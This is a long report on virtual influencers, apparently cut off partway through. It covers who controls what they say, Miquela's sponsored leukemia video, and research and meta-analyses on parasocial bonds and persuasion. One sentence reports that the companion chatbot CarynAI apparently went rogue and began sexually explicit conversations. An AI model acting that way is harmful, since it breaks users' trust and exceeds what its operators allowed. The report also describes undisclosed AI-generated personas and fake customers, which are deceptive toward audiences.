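# Virtual influencers as political persuaders, and who controls what they say

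## What a virtual influencer is and who stands behind one

A virtual influencer is a computer-generated character with its own social media account, where it gathers followers and endorses products, causes or opinions as a human creator would. Fictional pop singers in Japanese animation preceded such characters in the 1980s, but Instagram let them post about a daily life. Duran San Juan (2026), in *Cuáles son las 10 de creadoras de contenido hechas con IA*, put Lu do Magalu, the public face of the Brazilian retailer Magalu, at 9 million followers and Miquela, a freckled "robot" with a Californian back story, at 2.2 million. The online creation platform Kapwing estimated that one post earns roughly $34,000 for the company behind Lu and $74,000 for the company behind Miquela (The Star, *They're famous. They're everywhere. And they're fake*, 2025).

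Some of these accounts also take political positions. Durante (2026) notes in *The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist* that Miquela's account has backed Black Lives Matter between fashion campaigns. A virtual character has no convictions, so its views come from someone else, and who that is matters more when the account discusses an election than when it promotes a handbag.

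Researchers' definitions of virtual influencers differ mainly in the people they include. *Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement* defines one as a fictional character operated by a professional or agency that decides its looks, personality and life story. *From anthropomorphism to prosocial intention* adds the client, defining virtual influencers as personas that communicate "on behalf of brands and causes". *The Paradox in AI Influencer Engagement* defines an AI influencer as an entity that AI controls autonomously. Only a few of the well-known accounts fit that last definition, since most have staff who plan and approve the posts. This report uses "virtual influencer" for all of them, whether people or AI write the words.

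A deepfake of a real person is not a virtual influencer, because it uses the identity and reputation of someone who exists. Nor is a customer-service chatbot, because it answers queries and has neither a life story nor a following.

### Four kinds

One common way to sort virtual influencers is by looks. *How emotional expression in human-like virtual influencers drives user engagement* separates them into cartoon-like, animal-like and human-like ones. Asking where their words come from, and what followers know about that, is more useful for working out who is speaking.

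Miquela is the standard example of a studio-made character that admits to being artificial. Trevor McFedries, a DJ and music producer, and Sara DeCou created it at Brud, a Los Angeles start-up, and the account's first post went up on 23 April 2016, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI influencer*. For two years Brud left people guessing whether they were looking at a heavily filtered model, an actress or a drawing. A guest in WBUR's *RIP Lil Miquela* (2024) recalled that when asked whether Miquela was real, the company answered "as real as Rihanna", and she thought the mystery drew people in. In April 2018, a rival character "hacked" the account in a staged feud, and a post appeared with the words "I'm a robot", which CNN's *Instagram star isn't what she seems. But brands are buying in* (2018) reported as a confession. That claim was also untrue, since Miquela was only a series of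 pictures made by a company. The present owner, Dapper Labs, deliberately keeps the character looking computer-generated.

A VTuber, short for "virtual YouTuber", is a live performer behind an animated avatar. A webcam and software track the performer's face and movements and transfer them to a drawn or three-dimensional figure, usually during a live stream. Kizuna AI, which made the form popular in Japan from late 2016, had a human voice actor, Nozomi Kasuga, despite the "AI" in its name. The Japanese word for the performer is *nakanohito*, "the person inside", and viewers know there is such a person even when they do not know who it is.

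Photorealistic AI-generated personas can pass for people. Mia Zelu, an AI persona whose account showed her at Wimbledon in 2025, gained 169,000 followers in a few months. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that an anonymous team curated the account and put no AI label on the posts. The profile text included the words "AI influencer", but many commenters still seemed to think she was real. How well a persona passes therefore varies from follower to follower. *Real Talk, Virtual Faces* (2026) describes an audience that "knows, infers, or debates" that a persona is synthetic.

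Making such a persona takes far less labour than making Miquela did. Rijo describes the usual process, in which the operator writes a brief with a name, age, city and back story, then adapts an image model using reference pictures so that the same face appears in hundreds of posts. Software produces the voice separately, and a language model may draft captions and replies to private messages.

An autonomous persona is run by an AI model that writes and publishes posts and replies with little or no human approval of each one. Neuro-sama, which drew attention on the streaming site Twitch from December 2022, combines a language model with a speech synthesiser to answer viewers live. It looks like any other VTuber, but no human performs the character.

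These kinds overlap, and researchers have often failed to distinguish them. *Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles* notes that much earlier work put very different characters in one category, or dates from before generative AI made photorealistic personas cheap to make. A finding about a cartoon singer may not apply to Mia Zelu.

### What goes on in the follower

Four terms from the study of media and advertising describe how people respond to such characters, and all of them predate virtual influencers.

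Parasocial interaction is the feeling, while watching, of being in contact with a media figure who does not know you. Someone who says "good evening" back to a television newsreader is experiencing this. A parasocial relationship is the lasting one-sided bond that can grow out of many such moments. A listener who has heard the same radio host at breakfast for ten years, and who worries when the host is off sick, has a parasocial relationship even when the radio is off.

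Source credibility is how expert, trustworthy and attractive an audience judges the source of a message to be. Most people would trust a dentist's advice on toothpaste over a toothpaste seller's. Audiences base these judgments of a human speaker, at least loosely, on the speaker's actual life, but a persona's life is made up by its designers. Brud's founders picked Miquela's age and ethnicity because they thought both were underrepresented in the media, WBUR reports. The Barcelona agency The Clueless, which runs a photorealistic persona called Aitana López, carefully chose even her star sign, according to *The rise of AI-generated influencers*.

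Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and of how they are doing it. A shopper uses it when they recognise "only two left at this price" as a sales trick. Followers of a virtual influencer may have only part of this knowledge. For example, they may know that Miquela is computer-generated but have no idea who paid for this week's story.

### The people behind the persona

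Five parties can be involved in getting a message to a follower. The backer pays for the message or directs it, and doesn't have to appear as its source. The owner holds the rights to the character and the account, and can sell or close them. The operator runs the account day to day and decides what to post. If generative AI is involved, a model provider supplies the model that produces the images, voice or words. The platform, such as Instagram or TikTok, distributes the posts and sets the rules for labelling them.

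A virtual influencer can change owners without changing its appearance. Dapper Labs, a blockchain company known for the digital collectibles CryptoKitties and NBA Top Shot, bought Brud, the creator of Lil Miquela, in October 2021. The purchase was meant to help build a unit for decentralized autonomous organizations, online groups run through rules and votes on a blockchain, according to The Block's *Dapper Labs acquires Lil Miquela creator Brud* (2021). Four years later, in a New York Times article republished by The Star, Dapper vice president Ridhima Kahn attributed the purchase to the promise of virtual influencers. Under either explanation, Dapper acquired the account along with the attachment its followers had formed under Brud.

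One party can also fill several roles. Magalu owns Lu and is the main cause the character promotes. When Meta launched 28 AI characters in September 2023, it was their owner, model provider and platform. With VTubers, the roles are often split between the agency, which owns the character, and the performer, who supplies everything fans hear. When the agency Nijisanji dismissed the performer behind Selen Tatsuki in 2024, she had to give up that character and continued as a new one, Dokibird. When the team is anonymous, as with Mia Zelu, outsiders can identify the platform and very little else.

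### Animator, author and principal

The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in *Footing* (Goffman, 1979) that the everyday notion of a "speaker" combines roles that should be separated. The essay, reprinted in *Forms of Talk* (Goffman, 1981), distinguishes three. The animator is the "talking machine", the body that the sound comes out of. The author has selected the sentiments and the words. The principal is the one whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) gives the example of a press secretary voicing a government statement that a speechwriter wrote and the head of state answers for.

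One person can fill all three roles, and Goffman thought this typical of lecturers. The same is true of a woman who films herself praising a frying pan she bought with her own money. Goffman also noted that people routinely read out words they did not write and do not believe, which is roughly what a human influencer does with a sponsor's script. But that influencer is still the animator, with a name and a reputation that a false claim can damage.

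The people who animate a studio-made character, write for it and stand behind its opinions are all off screen. Followers see what Goffman calls a "figure", someone who belongs to the world of the story, like the "I" in an anecdote about the speaker's childhood.

| | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human creator, unsponsored | the creator | the creator | the creator |
| Studio-made character | the studio's artists and voice | the operator's writers | owner or backer |
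| VTuber | the performer | mostly the performer | the performer, agency or sponsor |
| Photorealistic AI persona | image and voice models that the operator runs | the operator, perhaps with a language model | operator or backer |
| Autonomous persona | image and voice models | a language model, within the operator's instructions | operator or backer, though neither may have seen the words |

The principal is the hardest to identify, because a principal can speak through a character that appears to disagree with it. The Nation's *Branding Fake Justice for Generation Z* reproduced a caption from Miquela's account in which the character called her identity "a choice Brud made in order to sell me to brands" and vowed never to forgive the company. Brud ran the account, so it very probably wrote the caption itself, and the apparent rebellion made Miquela look more independent than any praise of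 Brud could have.

McFedries has been fairly open that the stories were meant to promote his own views. In a podcast interview that WBUR replayed, he described wanting fiction as gripping as a Kardashian's feed that would "imbue these ideologies that make for a more tolerant, empathetic world". Whatever the merits of those ideologies, people following a character presented as a 19-year-old from Downey, California, would not have known that they were a music producer's.

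### One post, taken apart

On 29 May 2025, three weeks after a video about a nosebleed on set, Miquela's TikTok account posted a video of the character in a hospital chair, announcing that doctors had found leukemia. *AI Influencer Slammed for 'Disrespectful' Cancer Diagnosis Reveal* (Chinman, 2025), a report for People magazine, describes a sponsored-partnership label naming NMDP, the American bone marrow donor registry, and on-screen text stating that Miquela is not human and that the symptoms were dramatized to reflect real patients' experience.

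NMDP backed the campaign and supplied its cause. According to its press release, doctors at US transplant centers ask for donors aged 18 to 30 in 66 percent of cases, and the campaign was meant to "leverage the deep online relationships many have with virtual influencers" (NMDP, 2025). These relationships are effectively parasocial, and they were the reason for hiring the character.

Several groups shaped what Miquela said. NMDP set the storyline, from diagnosis through treatment to the search for a donor. For accounts of what the illness is like, it drew on a council of twelve people, who worked with six of its ambassadors. Patients, donors and medical staff all contributed. Dapper Labs' team routinely creates Miquela's story lines, images and captions, so it most likely made the picture of the hospital chair and chose the final wording, though neither organisation has published who wrote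 which line.

It is even less clear who was paid and how much. The partnership mark means that NMDP sponsored the post, and Dapper Labs, as Miquela's owner and operator, would be the likely recipient of any payment. But neither the press release nor Chinman's report mentions a fee or a payee. Kapwing's $74,000 is a general estimate for Miquela's account, and NMDP, as a nonprofit, may have paid a very different amount or no cash at all.

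In Goffman's terms, NMDP is plainly the principal of the video's appeal to join the registry, but the sentence about Miquela's diagnosis has no principal, because nobody was committed to its being true. According to the press release, "Miquela's diagnosis is scripted, but the crisis is real." The appeal drew its force from the scripted diagnosis, and many commenters found that disrespectful to people who really have cancer. One told Miquela it would have been better to say "I wanted to use my platform to raise awareness of leukemia". Even this suggestion treats the platform as hers, though it belongs to Dapper Labs.

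## How people become attached to a character that does not exist

NMDP hired Miquela because it believed that many people have deep relationships with virtual influencers. Research partly supports this belief. In experiments, people have reported feeling about as close to a computer-generated character as to a human creator, or only somewhat less close. But most of these experiments lasted a few minutes, and the "virtual influencer" was often a real woman behind a filter, photo editing or a digital avatar.

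Psychologists usually keep the word "attachment" for strong ties, such as a small child's to a parent. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and AI chatbots. The reviewers concluded that these bonds can be personally meaningful, but that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. A chatbot responds to its user, whereas a virtual influencer mostly posts the same thing to everyone. Attachment to a virtual influencer is therefore best understood as fondness and familiarity.

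### How the bond forms

In *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers*, Stein, Breves and Anders (2022) describe parasocial interaction as a response in which the viewer thinks about the figure, feels something for it, and may react outwardly, for example by laughing at a joke. Viewers respond more strongly when the figure addresses them directly, as streamers usually do. After many such interactions with the same figure, the viewer may come to regard it as something like a friend, or even a romantic partner.

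Influencers encourage attachment by talking about their private lives, and a few posts can be enough. *Artificial presence, real-life influence?* (Saumer, Neureiter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with an invented Instagram influencer called Ava, whose three posts were about her trouble sleeping. The first began "As many of you know, I have been dealing with on-and-off insomnia", and the second mentioned "so many messages from you guys". Ava had no followers and nobody had written to her, but the posts would give a reader the impression of an open person with a long-standing audience.

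Followers also feel closer to people who seem like them. Stein and colleagues cite Turner (1993), who found that viewers responded more strongly to television characters who seemed to share their attitudes, social background and looks. The people behind a virtual influencer can choose an audience and design a character to resemble it, whereas a human creator has to find an audience with whom they have something in common.

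A continuing story gives followers a reason to come back, and each episode is another chance for self-disclosure. In Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers*, the advertising researcher Juan Mundel argues that people may find it hard to judge recommendations from an AI influencer that is new and has no story. By the time Miquela announced a leukemia diagnosis, the character's writers had been adding to its past for nine years.

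*When parasocial relationships meet food technology neophobia* proposes that attractiveness makes people willing to follow a character, a consistent persona seems natural to them, and self-disclosure gradually teaches them about its daily life, preferences and values. In this account, the character eventually feels familiar enough that its recommendations no longer seem like mere advertising.

Surveys fit this sequence but cannot confirm it. Shaji, Mrad and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Parasocial Relationship Theory*, found that people reported stronger parasocial relationships with virtual influencers whom they considered attractive and who disclosed intimate things, suited the brand they promoted and were open about sponsorship. People with stronger relationships also reported a greater intention to buy. But the influence could run the other way, since someone already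 fond of a character may well rate it as more attractive and open.

Followers may also become attached to a character such as Miquela partly through the company of other fans. Yin, Pei and colleagues, in *Virtual influencer marketing*, surveyed 372 people in China who could name a virtual influencer they followed. More than half had followed the character for over a year, and nearly three quarters had commented on its posts. Those who felt emotionally part of the character's fan community also reported a stronger bond with the character, and this sense of belonging mattered more than simply thinking of oneself as a member.

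### Social cues and the uncanny valley

Researchers have two main accounts of how people respond to a figure that looks human but isn't, and they lead to different predictions.

According to the social-response account, which Yin and colleagues call the "computers are social actors" framework, people apply their social habits to anything with enough human cues, such as a face or a voice. Saumer and colleagues point out that people are polite to machines, empathize with robots in distress and even apply stereotypes to them. Ma and Li (2024) note that people can form a social connection with a nonhuman agent when they see human qualities in it, and that many virtual influencers both look human and interact socially with their followers. If this account is right, knowing that Miquela is computer-generated should do little to weaken the bond, because the response doesn't depend on a considered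 belief about what Miquela is.

Research on body image suggests something similar. *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 300 women viewed matched Instagram photos of human and AI-generated influencers. The AI-generated ones seemed to harm the women's body image to a similar degree, even though it makes little sense to compare oneself with a body that nobody has.

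The uncanny valley is the discomfort people can feel when something artificial appears almost human, perhaps because its expressions are unnatural or its movements too smooth. The "valley" is a dip in the curve of how much people like a figure as it becomes more human. Liking rises at first, falls when the figure is nearly human, and rises again for actual humans. A cartoon character should therefore appeal to people more than a flawed imitation of a person, and a persona that passes for human should cause no discomfort.

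Patricia Huddleston, who worked with Mundel on the Michigan State study, gives a different reason why a very humanlike influencer might put people off: they may think the brand is trying to trick them. Being open about the character being virtual could prevent that suspicion, but it would not make the face less eerie.

Some researchers also expect people to feel less close to a figure the less human it is, and so least close to a cartoon. If there is an uncanny valley, people should instead feel least close to a nearly human figure.

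### Three minutes with CodeMiko

Before collecting any data, Stein and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that viewers would respond more strongly to a human than to a virtual influencer. They then randomly assigned 179 people, most of them university students, to watch a three-minute recording of one of two Twitch streamers, who both wore witch costumes and played the same part of the horror game *Resident Evil 8*. Of these viewers, 86 watched MeghanYeah, a human on camera, and 93 watched CodeMiko, a highly realistic digital figure. Afterward, everyone answered 15 questions about parasocial interaction, such as whether they had liked the streamer or felt compelled to tell the streamer their opinion.

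On a scale from 1 to 5, CodeMiko scored 3.09 for parasocial interaction and MeghanYeah 3.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .295). Viewers rated CodeMiko lower for having a humanlike mind (3.35 against 4.07) and for similarity to themselves (1.85 against 2.21). Lower ratings on both went with weaker parasocial interaction, so these ratings don't explain why CodeMiko did not score lower overall.

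To find out, Stein and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides the difference between two groups into the parts that run through measured impressions and a remainder. They coded the groups so that positive numbers favour the human. MeghanYeah gained 0.10 points from seeming to have a more humanlike mind and 0.09 from seeming more similar to the viewer. Looking human (−0.03) and being someone viewers wanted to be like (0.01) made almost no difference. The remainder was −0.26, in CodeMiko's favour:

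0.10 + 0.09 − 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.26 = −0.09

Something about CodeMiko therefore made up for seeming less human. Stein and colleagues suspect novelty, in which case the advantage might wear off and leave the human ahead. Mirowska and Arsenyan (2023) raise the possibility in *Sweet escape* that virtual influencers offer an escape from emotional experience. But other differences between the two clips could also have contributed. CodeMiko's clip, for example, included a small box of messages from other viewers, while MeghanYeah's showed only the latest message. With only one clip of each kind, the study cannot separate the effect of an influencer being virtual from the effect of CodeMiko in particular.

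CodeMiko is also a VTuber, performed live by the streamer Youna Kang. The clip did not mention Kang, but viewers were watching her reactions to the game. The experiment therefore tested a human performance shown through a digital body, and its result applies better to other VTubers than to a character like Miquela.

Viewers had little interest in seeing more of either streamer, with average scores of 1.57 for CodeMiko and 1.72 for MeghanYeah on the same five-point scale. People can apparently experience moderate parasocial interaction with someone they have little wish to watch again, so a score taken after three minutes is weak evidence about relationships that last for years.

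### Three versions of Ava

In October 2021, Saumer and colleagues showed the Ava posts to 443 people in the United Kingdom aged 16 to 26. Every group read the same captions. One group saw unedited photos of a real woman, another saw photos the researchers had edited to look computer-generated, and another saw a cartoon version. Participants rated their parasocial interaction with Ava from 1 to 7.

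On average, participants felt closest to the human Ava. The edited version scored 0.31 points lower, about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individual scores vary), and the cartoon scored 0.59 points lower, about two fifths. These gaps are modest. The average across all participants was 3.45, below the middle of the scale, so few people felt very close to any version of Ava.

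The results of Saumer and colleagues fit the simple idea that people feel less close to a figure the less human it looks. The researchers interpret them as a sign of the uncanny valley, but in that case the edited, nearly human Ava would have scored lowest, and instead the cartoon did. They also asked whether computer-generated influencers in general are creepy, rather than whether Ava was.

Trouble sleeping mattered more than the kind of picture. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of sleep problems, people scored 0.64 points higher on parasocial interaction, whichever version of Ava they saw. Some of this link was built into the questionnaire, which counted statements such as "The influencer is very similar to me" as part of parasocial interaction, so the result is weaker evidence that similarity creates closeness than it looks.

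The same problem makes it harder to compare Ava with CodeMiko. Both teams based their questions on the same earlier set of scales, but Stein and colleagues included items about how closely viewers had observed the streamer. Novelty could raise the score on those items without making viewers feel closer to the streamer. Saumer and colleagues asked more about identification and emotional connection, where an artificial character is at a greater disadvantage.

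Participants who felt closer to Ava were also more inclined to live healthily to avoid sleep problems. Each extra point of parasocial interaction was associated with a 0.28-point increase in intentions on a seven-point scale, while the version of Ava they saw had no direct effect. Multiplying 0.28 by the drop in closeness caused by editing the photos suggests that editing would have lowered intentions by less than a tenth of a point. A virtual influencer can create slightly less closeness than a human and still be almost as persuasive, at least when the advice is as uncontroversial as cutting down on coffee.

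### A month with a filtered face

An experiment in the Netherlands more closely resembled how people follow influencers. According to *Study*, an article in the marketing magazine MediaCat, the researchers paired 185 young women with either a human or a supposedly AI-generated female influencer. Each woman interacted with a post or story every day for a month and answered questions five times about her connection with the influencer.

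The researchers wanted to know how far the women would progress through four stages:

- initiation, when people form a first impression;
- experimentation, when they look for more information;
- intensification, when they consume more of the influencer's content and feel a stronger connection;
- integration, when the influencer becomes part of their identity.

The researchers expected the women to reach the later stages more often with the human influencer, but both groups progressed similarly. On the last day, they staged a "breakup" by telling the women that they had just seen the influencer's final post. The two groups did not differ significantly in how intensely they reacted.

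Both groups followed the same profile, which used photos of a real woman. For one group, the researchers made the influencer "virtual" by putting the photos through a Snapchat cartoon filter and adding hashtags such as #virtualinfluencer. The experiment therefore shows that a filter and some hashtags do not noticeably slow the growth of a bond, but it does not show that people bond just as readily with a character whose face, life and opinions are all invented. It also could not test the uncanny valley, because a cartoon filter does not produce a nearly human face.

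Failing to find a difference also does not show that there was none. If the true gap between the two groups was as large as the gap between the human and the edited Ava, a single comparison of two equal groups drawn from 185 people would detect it less than one time in three. Measuring each woman five times makes detection more likely, but MediaCat does not give the figures needed to work out by how much.

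To support a claim of equality, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter in practice, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. MediaCat does not mention such a test, and Stein and colleagues did not run one, though their figures allow a rough check. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.25 points in CodeMiko's favour to 0.07 in MeghanYeah's. A large human advantage is therefore unlikely for those two clips, but a moderate advantage for CodeMiko remains plausible. However, Yin and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that people formed weaker parasocial connections with virtual influencers than with human ones.

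The Dutch experiment is still valuable because few researchers follow people over time. Breves and van Berlo (2025), in *Causal Dynamics of Parasocial Relationships*, say that the field relies heavily on one-off surveys and experiments, which show little about how a bond develops or what causes it. But the Dutch women looked at the account every day because that was their task. Outside the experiment, people can stop whenever they like, and many may never start, so the study cannot show how many would have chosen to follow the cartoon-filtered influencer.

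### Known to be artificial, or believed to be human

Someone can be attached to Miquela the way readers are attached to a character in a novel. Someone who believes Mia Zelu is a real young woman at Wimbledon has a different sort of bond. The studies differ in which of these situations they cover.

| Source | Whom participants saw | What they knew | Length of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | a live performer behind a digital avatar | the figure looked digital; the clip did not mention the performer | 3 minutes |
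| Saumer and colleagues | a real woman in unedited, edited or cartoon form | nothing; they had to guess | 3 posts |
| MediaCat (Dutch experiment) | a real woman, with or without a cartoon filter | hashtags called the filtered version virtual | a month |
| Michigan State University | an AI-generated influencer | that it was AI-generated | one endorsement |
| Yin and colleagues | virtual influencers they already followed | that the influencer was virtual | under a month to over 3 years |

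The evidence is strongest for characters that people know to be artificial. In the Michigan State study, Zheran Liu, Mundel and Huddleston found that people judged an AI influencer as both a technology and a social actor, which the researchers call its "dual identity". Participants considered whether it was useful and whether they liked it, trusted it and felt that it understood them. Those who viewed it more positively, trusted it more and found it more useful reported more parasocial interaction. People who reported more parasocial interaction were also more willing to accept AI influencers and buy what they promoted. The study shows that people can feel a connection to an influencer they know is artificial, but it measured only immediate responses to an endorsement, so it does not show how long the feeling lasts.

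A character can seem more real or less real even to people who know it is artificial. In an experiment reported in *What Drives Virtual Influencer's Impact?* (2023), all participants learned that an influencer called Isla Robin was computer-generated before rating how far she "came alive" in their minds. The researchers had already found that virtual influencers' posts got more engagement when the picture included companions, and they proposed that company makes such a character feel real and therefore easier to trust. *How Users Perceive and Respond to Digital Humans*, a review of research on virtual influencers, avatars and similar figures, also concludes that people can form a parasocial connection with a figure they know is artificial.

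Outside the laboratory, many people do not seem to dwell on whether an influencer is real. *Real Talk, Virtual Faces* compares 69,498 YouTube comments on three virtual influencers, including Miquela, and three human creators with similar content and subscriber numbers. An AI model sorted the comments by topic. Artificial identity came up in only 18.4 percent of the comments on virtual influencers, compared with 0.5 percent of those on humans. Negative comments were nearly twice as common for virtual influencers (12.5 percent against 6.7), although differences between the creators or their audiences could explain some of this.

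*The Paradox in AI Influencer Engagement* quotes an intimate comment that an AI influencer received: "You always understand me better than my real friends". It is unclear from the comment whether its writer thought a person would read it, but people can feel this way about something they know is an AI. Dogruel (2026), in *Beyond Human Bonds*, interviewed 12 users of the companion chatbot Replika and found that their relationships developed in stages much like those between humans, with self-disclosure deepening the intimacy. However, Replika answers each user individually, unlike a virtual influencer that only publishes posts.

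Much less is known about people who believe that a virtual influencer is human. Saumer and colleagues come closest to studying them. They did not tell participants what Ava was, and they acknowledge that some may have taken the edited version for a heavily photoshopped human. But they compared participants by which pictures they had seen, not by what they believed about Ava, so their results do not separate people who thought the edited Ava was human from those who realized she was not.

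Followers who believe a persona is human are probably much like followers of a human creator, so research on human creators is the better guide to how they feel. They are also likely to treat the persona's life story as evidence. If the persona describes losing a job or being refused medical treatment, a follower who knows it is artificial can ask who wrote the story and why, while one who thinks it is human will probably take it as a firsthand account. None of the studies in the table measured what happens to the bond, or to opinions formed through it, when such a follower learns that the persona is artificial.

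## What the attachment sells

A company that pays for a post by a virtual influencer reaches followers who may feel they know the character. A human creator could offer the same access, probably with a slightly stronger bond, so the bond alone does not explain why companies choose virtual influencers. Companies and agencies mostly give practical reasons. A character never departs from the script, never misses a shoot and has no private life to cause a scandal, and it may cost less than a famous person.

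### An agency tired of models

The Barcelona agency The Clueless created Aitana López, its pink-haired persona, after clients kept postponing or cancelling projects. Its founder, Rubén Cruz, concluded that the influencer or model was often at fault, not the design work, according to Llach (2024), in *Meet the Spanish AI model earning up to €10,000 a month*. Cruz wanted to stop depending on "other people who have egos, who have manias". The co-founder, Diana Núñez, put more weight on influencers' "skyrocketing costs" in an email to Hogg (2023), for *A Spanish agency became so sick of models and influencers*.

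The team meets every week to decide what the character will do, where it will go and which photos will appear. If it is spending a weekend in Madrid, designers put it there with AI tools and Photoshop. In the first month the team noticed that "people follow lives, not images", and gave the character a personality and a continuing story. In this case, the team plans the self-disclosure that makes followers feel close to a creator.

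The attachment also seems to survive followers learning that a character is artificial. Núñez told Hogg that many followers still expressed love for Aitana after the press revealed that the character was AI-generated. Núñez has an interest in saying so, but her account fits the experiments in which people felt close to figures they knew to be artificial.

The low cost is harder to judge. An advertiser pays just over €1,000 per advert, far below Kapwing's estimate for a post by Miquela. Aitana brings in about €3,000 in an average month, which has to cover the people who plan the character's life and make its pictures. The agency may earn more from the demand Aitana has created. Cruz told Llach that brands want a character of their own that represents their values, with "no continuity problems if they have to fire someone". The agency now offers custom avatars on its website, *Digital Identities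 & Campaigns*, with much the same pitch.

Controlling the script does not rule out scandal, as the reaction to Miquela's leukemia video showed. The people behind a persona can also get into trouble. Hogg describes CarynAI, a paid chatbot that imitated the human influencer Caryn Marjorie. Marjorie said it seemed to have gone rogue and begun sexually explicit conversations. Customers later lost access for at least a month after police arrested the chief executive of the company that ran it.

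### Customers who never existed

In June 2026 the Guardian reported that some brands were using AI to invent satisfied customers. The posts looked like real customers' experiences, and viewers had no way of knowing otherwise, according to PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026). An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Brands Use Undisclosed AI-Generated Influencers in Social Media Marketing* (2026) adds that the content creators have signed non-disclosure agreements, which would stop them from revealing the practice. No British regulation requires companies to disclose AI-generated content in adverts.

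Some of these computer-generated customers probably have no following, and so would not count as virtual influencers. A brand that uses one relies on the source credibility of a shopper with nothing to gain, since there is no parasocial relationship to draw on. But a shopper's testimony is useful evidence only if the shopper has used the product, and a computer-generated person cannot have done that.

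The consumer group Which? told the Guardian that 70 percent of people could not correctly identify all the real and fake videos it had shown them. Someone who got a single video wrong is counted in that 70 percent, so the figure does not show how often a typical fake fools viewers.

### Why most large advertisers hold back

In April 2025, the World Federation of Advertisers published a survey that asked its multinational members about AI influencers. *Major brands wary of using AI influencers* (Robitaille, 2025) reports that cost efficiency appealed to 77 percent, but 96 percent had concerns about whether consumers would trust and accept the characters. The prospect of fewer influencer scandals attracted 58 percent, and the same share worried about damage to the brand's reputation. Only 15 percent had tested an AI influencer, and 60 percent had no plans to.

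These percentages come from 33 people at 27 companies, so one person's answer moves a figure by about three percentage points. But the companies are large, with combined advertising budgets of about $65 billion.

Other figures also give reason for caution. On Collabstr, a platform that matches brands with creators, the share of brands willing to include AI creators in a campaign fell from 86 percent in October 2024 to 60 percent in 2025, according to Digiday's *Virtual influencers click with young audiences, yet brands' interest wanes* (2025). Digiday (2025) separately reported that the agency Linqia found 9 percent of marketers planned to work with virtual influencers in 2026. By April 2026, 78 percent of the 27 multinationals in a survey used AI in their public marketing, but only 18 percent of those, or about four companies, generated fully synthetic humans, according to the WFA's *Global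 brands call for clearer consensus on AI labelling as usage accelerates* (2026).

Young consumers seem less worried. Digiday cites a poll by the marketing platform Whop of 2,001 Generation Z Americans, in which 40 percent followed a virtual influencer and 33 percent said that an AI influencer had led them to buy something. The second figure is weak evidence of sales, because people do not always know why they bought something. Meanwhile, Miquela's Instagram account lost 141,837 followers in a year, and its engagement was lower than that of most accounts.

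### Pooling the experiments

Experiments give a better idea of whether virtual influencers sell, but their results conflict. The web appendix to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* lists one paper in which human influencers did better than virtual ones, two in which virtual influencers did better, and one that found no difference.

A meta-analysis combines such results. Researchers convert each result into an effect size, a number on a common scale, such as the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. They then average the effect sizes, usually giving more weight to larger studies, and check how much the studies vary. The average is more precise than any single result, but it keeps any fault that the studies share, such as measuring what people said they might buy rather than what they bought.

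In the main paper, Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain (2025) combined 571 effect sizes from 135 experiments. They found that human social media influencers promoted brands more effectively than virtual influencers, celebrities or the brands' own posts. Their model suggests that human influencers work by seeming credible and attractive. They used purchase intention as a stand-in for sales because earlier studies had seldom recorded actual purchases.

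*A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (Chu, Looi and Liu, Journal of Advertising Research, 2026) covers 46 experiments. People had less favourable attitudes toward virtual influencers and their messages than toward human ones, but virtual influencers matched humans on behavioural intentions and on behaviour where experimenters had recorded it. Human-like characters did better than anime-like ones on intentions and on how people perceived the characters, and the two were equally effective on other outcomes. This fits the experiment with Ava, in which the cartoon version came last.

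*Integrating frameworks in human computer interaction*, an earlier conference paper by the same three researchers, Looi, Chu and Liu, covered 75 experiments with 27,711 participants. Virtual influencers were generally less persuasive in these experiments, particularly in shaping perceptions and attitudes. So the finding that people like virtual influencers less is fairly secure. It is less certain that people are just as willing to act on their advice because, as with CodeMiko, that finding is based on not detecting a difference.

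Chu and colleagues found that virtual influencers were less persuasive than humans when the audience saw a low follower count or none, but about as persuasive when the count was high. Experiments with invented characters like Ava may therefore underestimate how persuasive an established account like Miquela's is, and a new persona probably starts at a disadvantage.

*How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* (2026) addresses a different question. It combines 186 effect sizes from 76 studies with 64,545 participants, but leaves out experiments that compare virtual influencers with humans. Its subject is which virtual influencers make people want to buy, and the main factor in its model is how human-like people find the character. Human-likeness has a direct effect of 0.25 on purchase intention. It also has an effect of 0.43 on credibility, which in turn affects purchase intention directly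 (0.10) and through engagement and attitude (0.36). The total is:

0.25 + 0.43 × (0.10 + 0.36) ≈ 0.45

These numbers are in standard deviations. Someone who finds a character more human-like than 84 percent of people do is one standard deviation above average. The model predicts that this person's purchase intention will be 0.45 standard deviations above average, higher than that of about 67 percent of people. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, that is about 0.8 points above average.

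This is a substantial effect if human-likeness is the cause, but as in the surveys of followers, fondness for the character may come first. An average of straight-line relationships could also hide an uncanny valley, since a dip near the human end would barely change the slope. Most importantly, the largest synthesis of research on virtual influencers cannot show how much the attachment itself sells, because too few studies reported the figures needed to include parasocial interaction.

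### Face cream and a food supplement

One large experiment did measure the bond. For *Effects of Product Type on Persuasion Mechanisms of Human and Virtual Influencers*, Rejón-Guardia, Palomas-Gómez and Molinillo (2026) recruited 1,681 social media users in public places in Spanish cities in 2024. The participants' average age was 26, and all of them already knew of at least one virtual influencer. The experiment had four groups, each combining a human or virtual influencer with either a cosmetic cream or a nutritional supplement. A separate group of students had rated the cream as something people buy for pleasure and the supplement as something people buy because it is useful.

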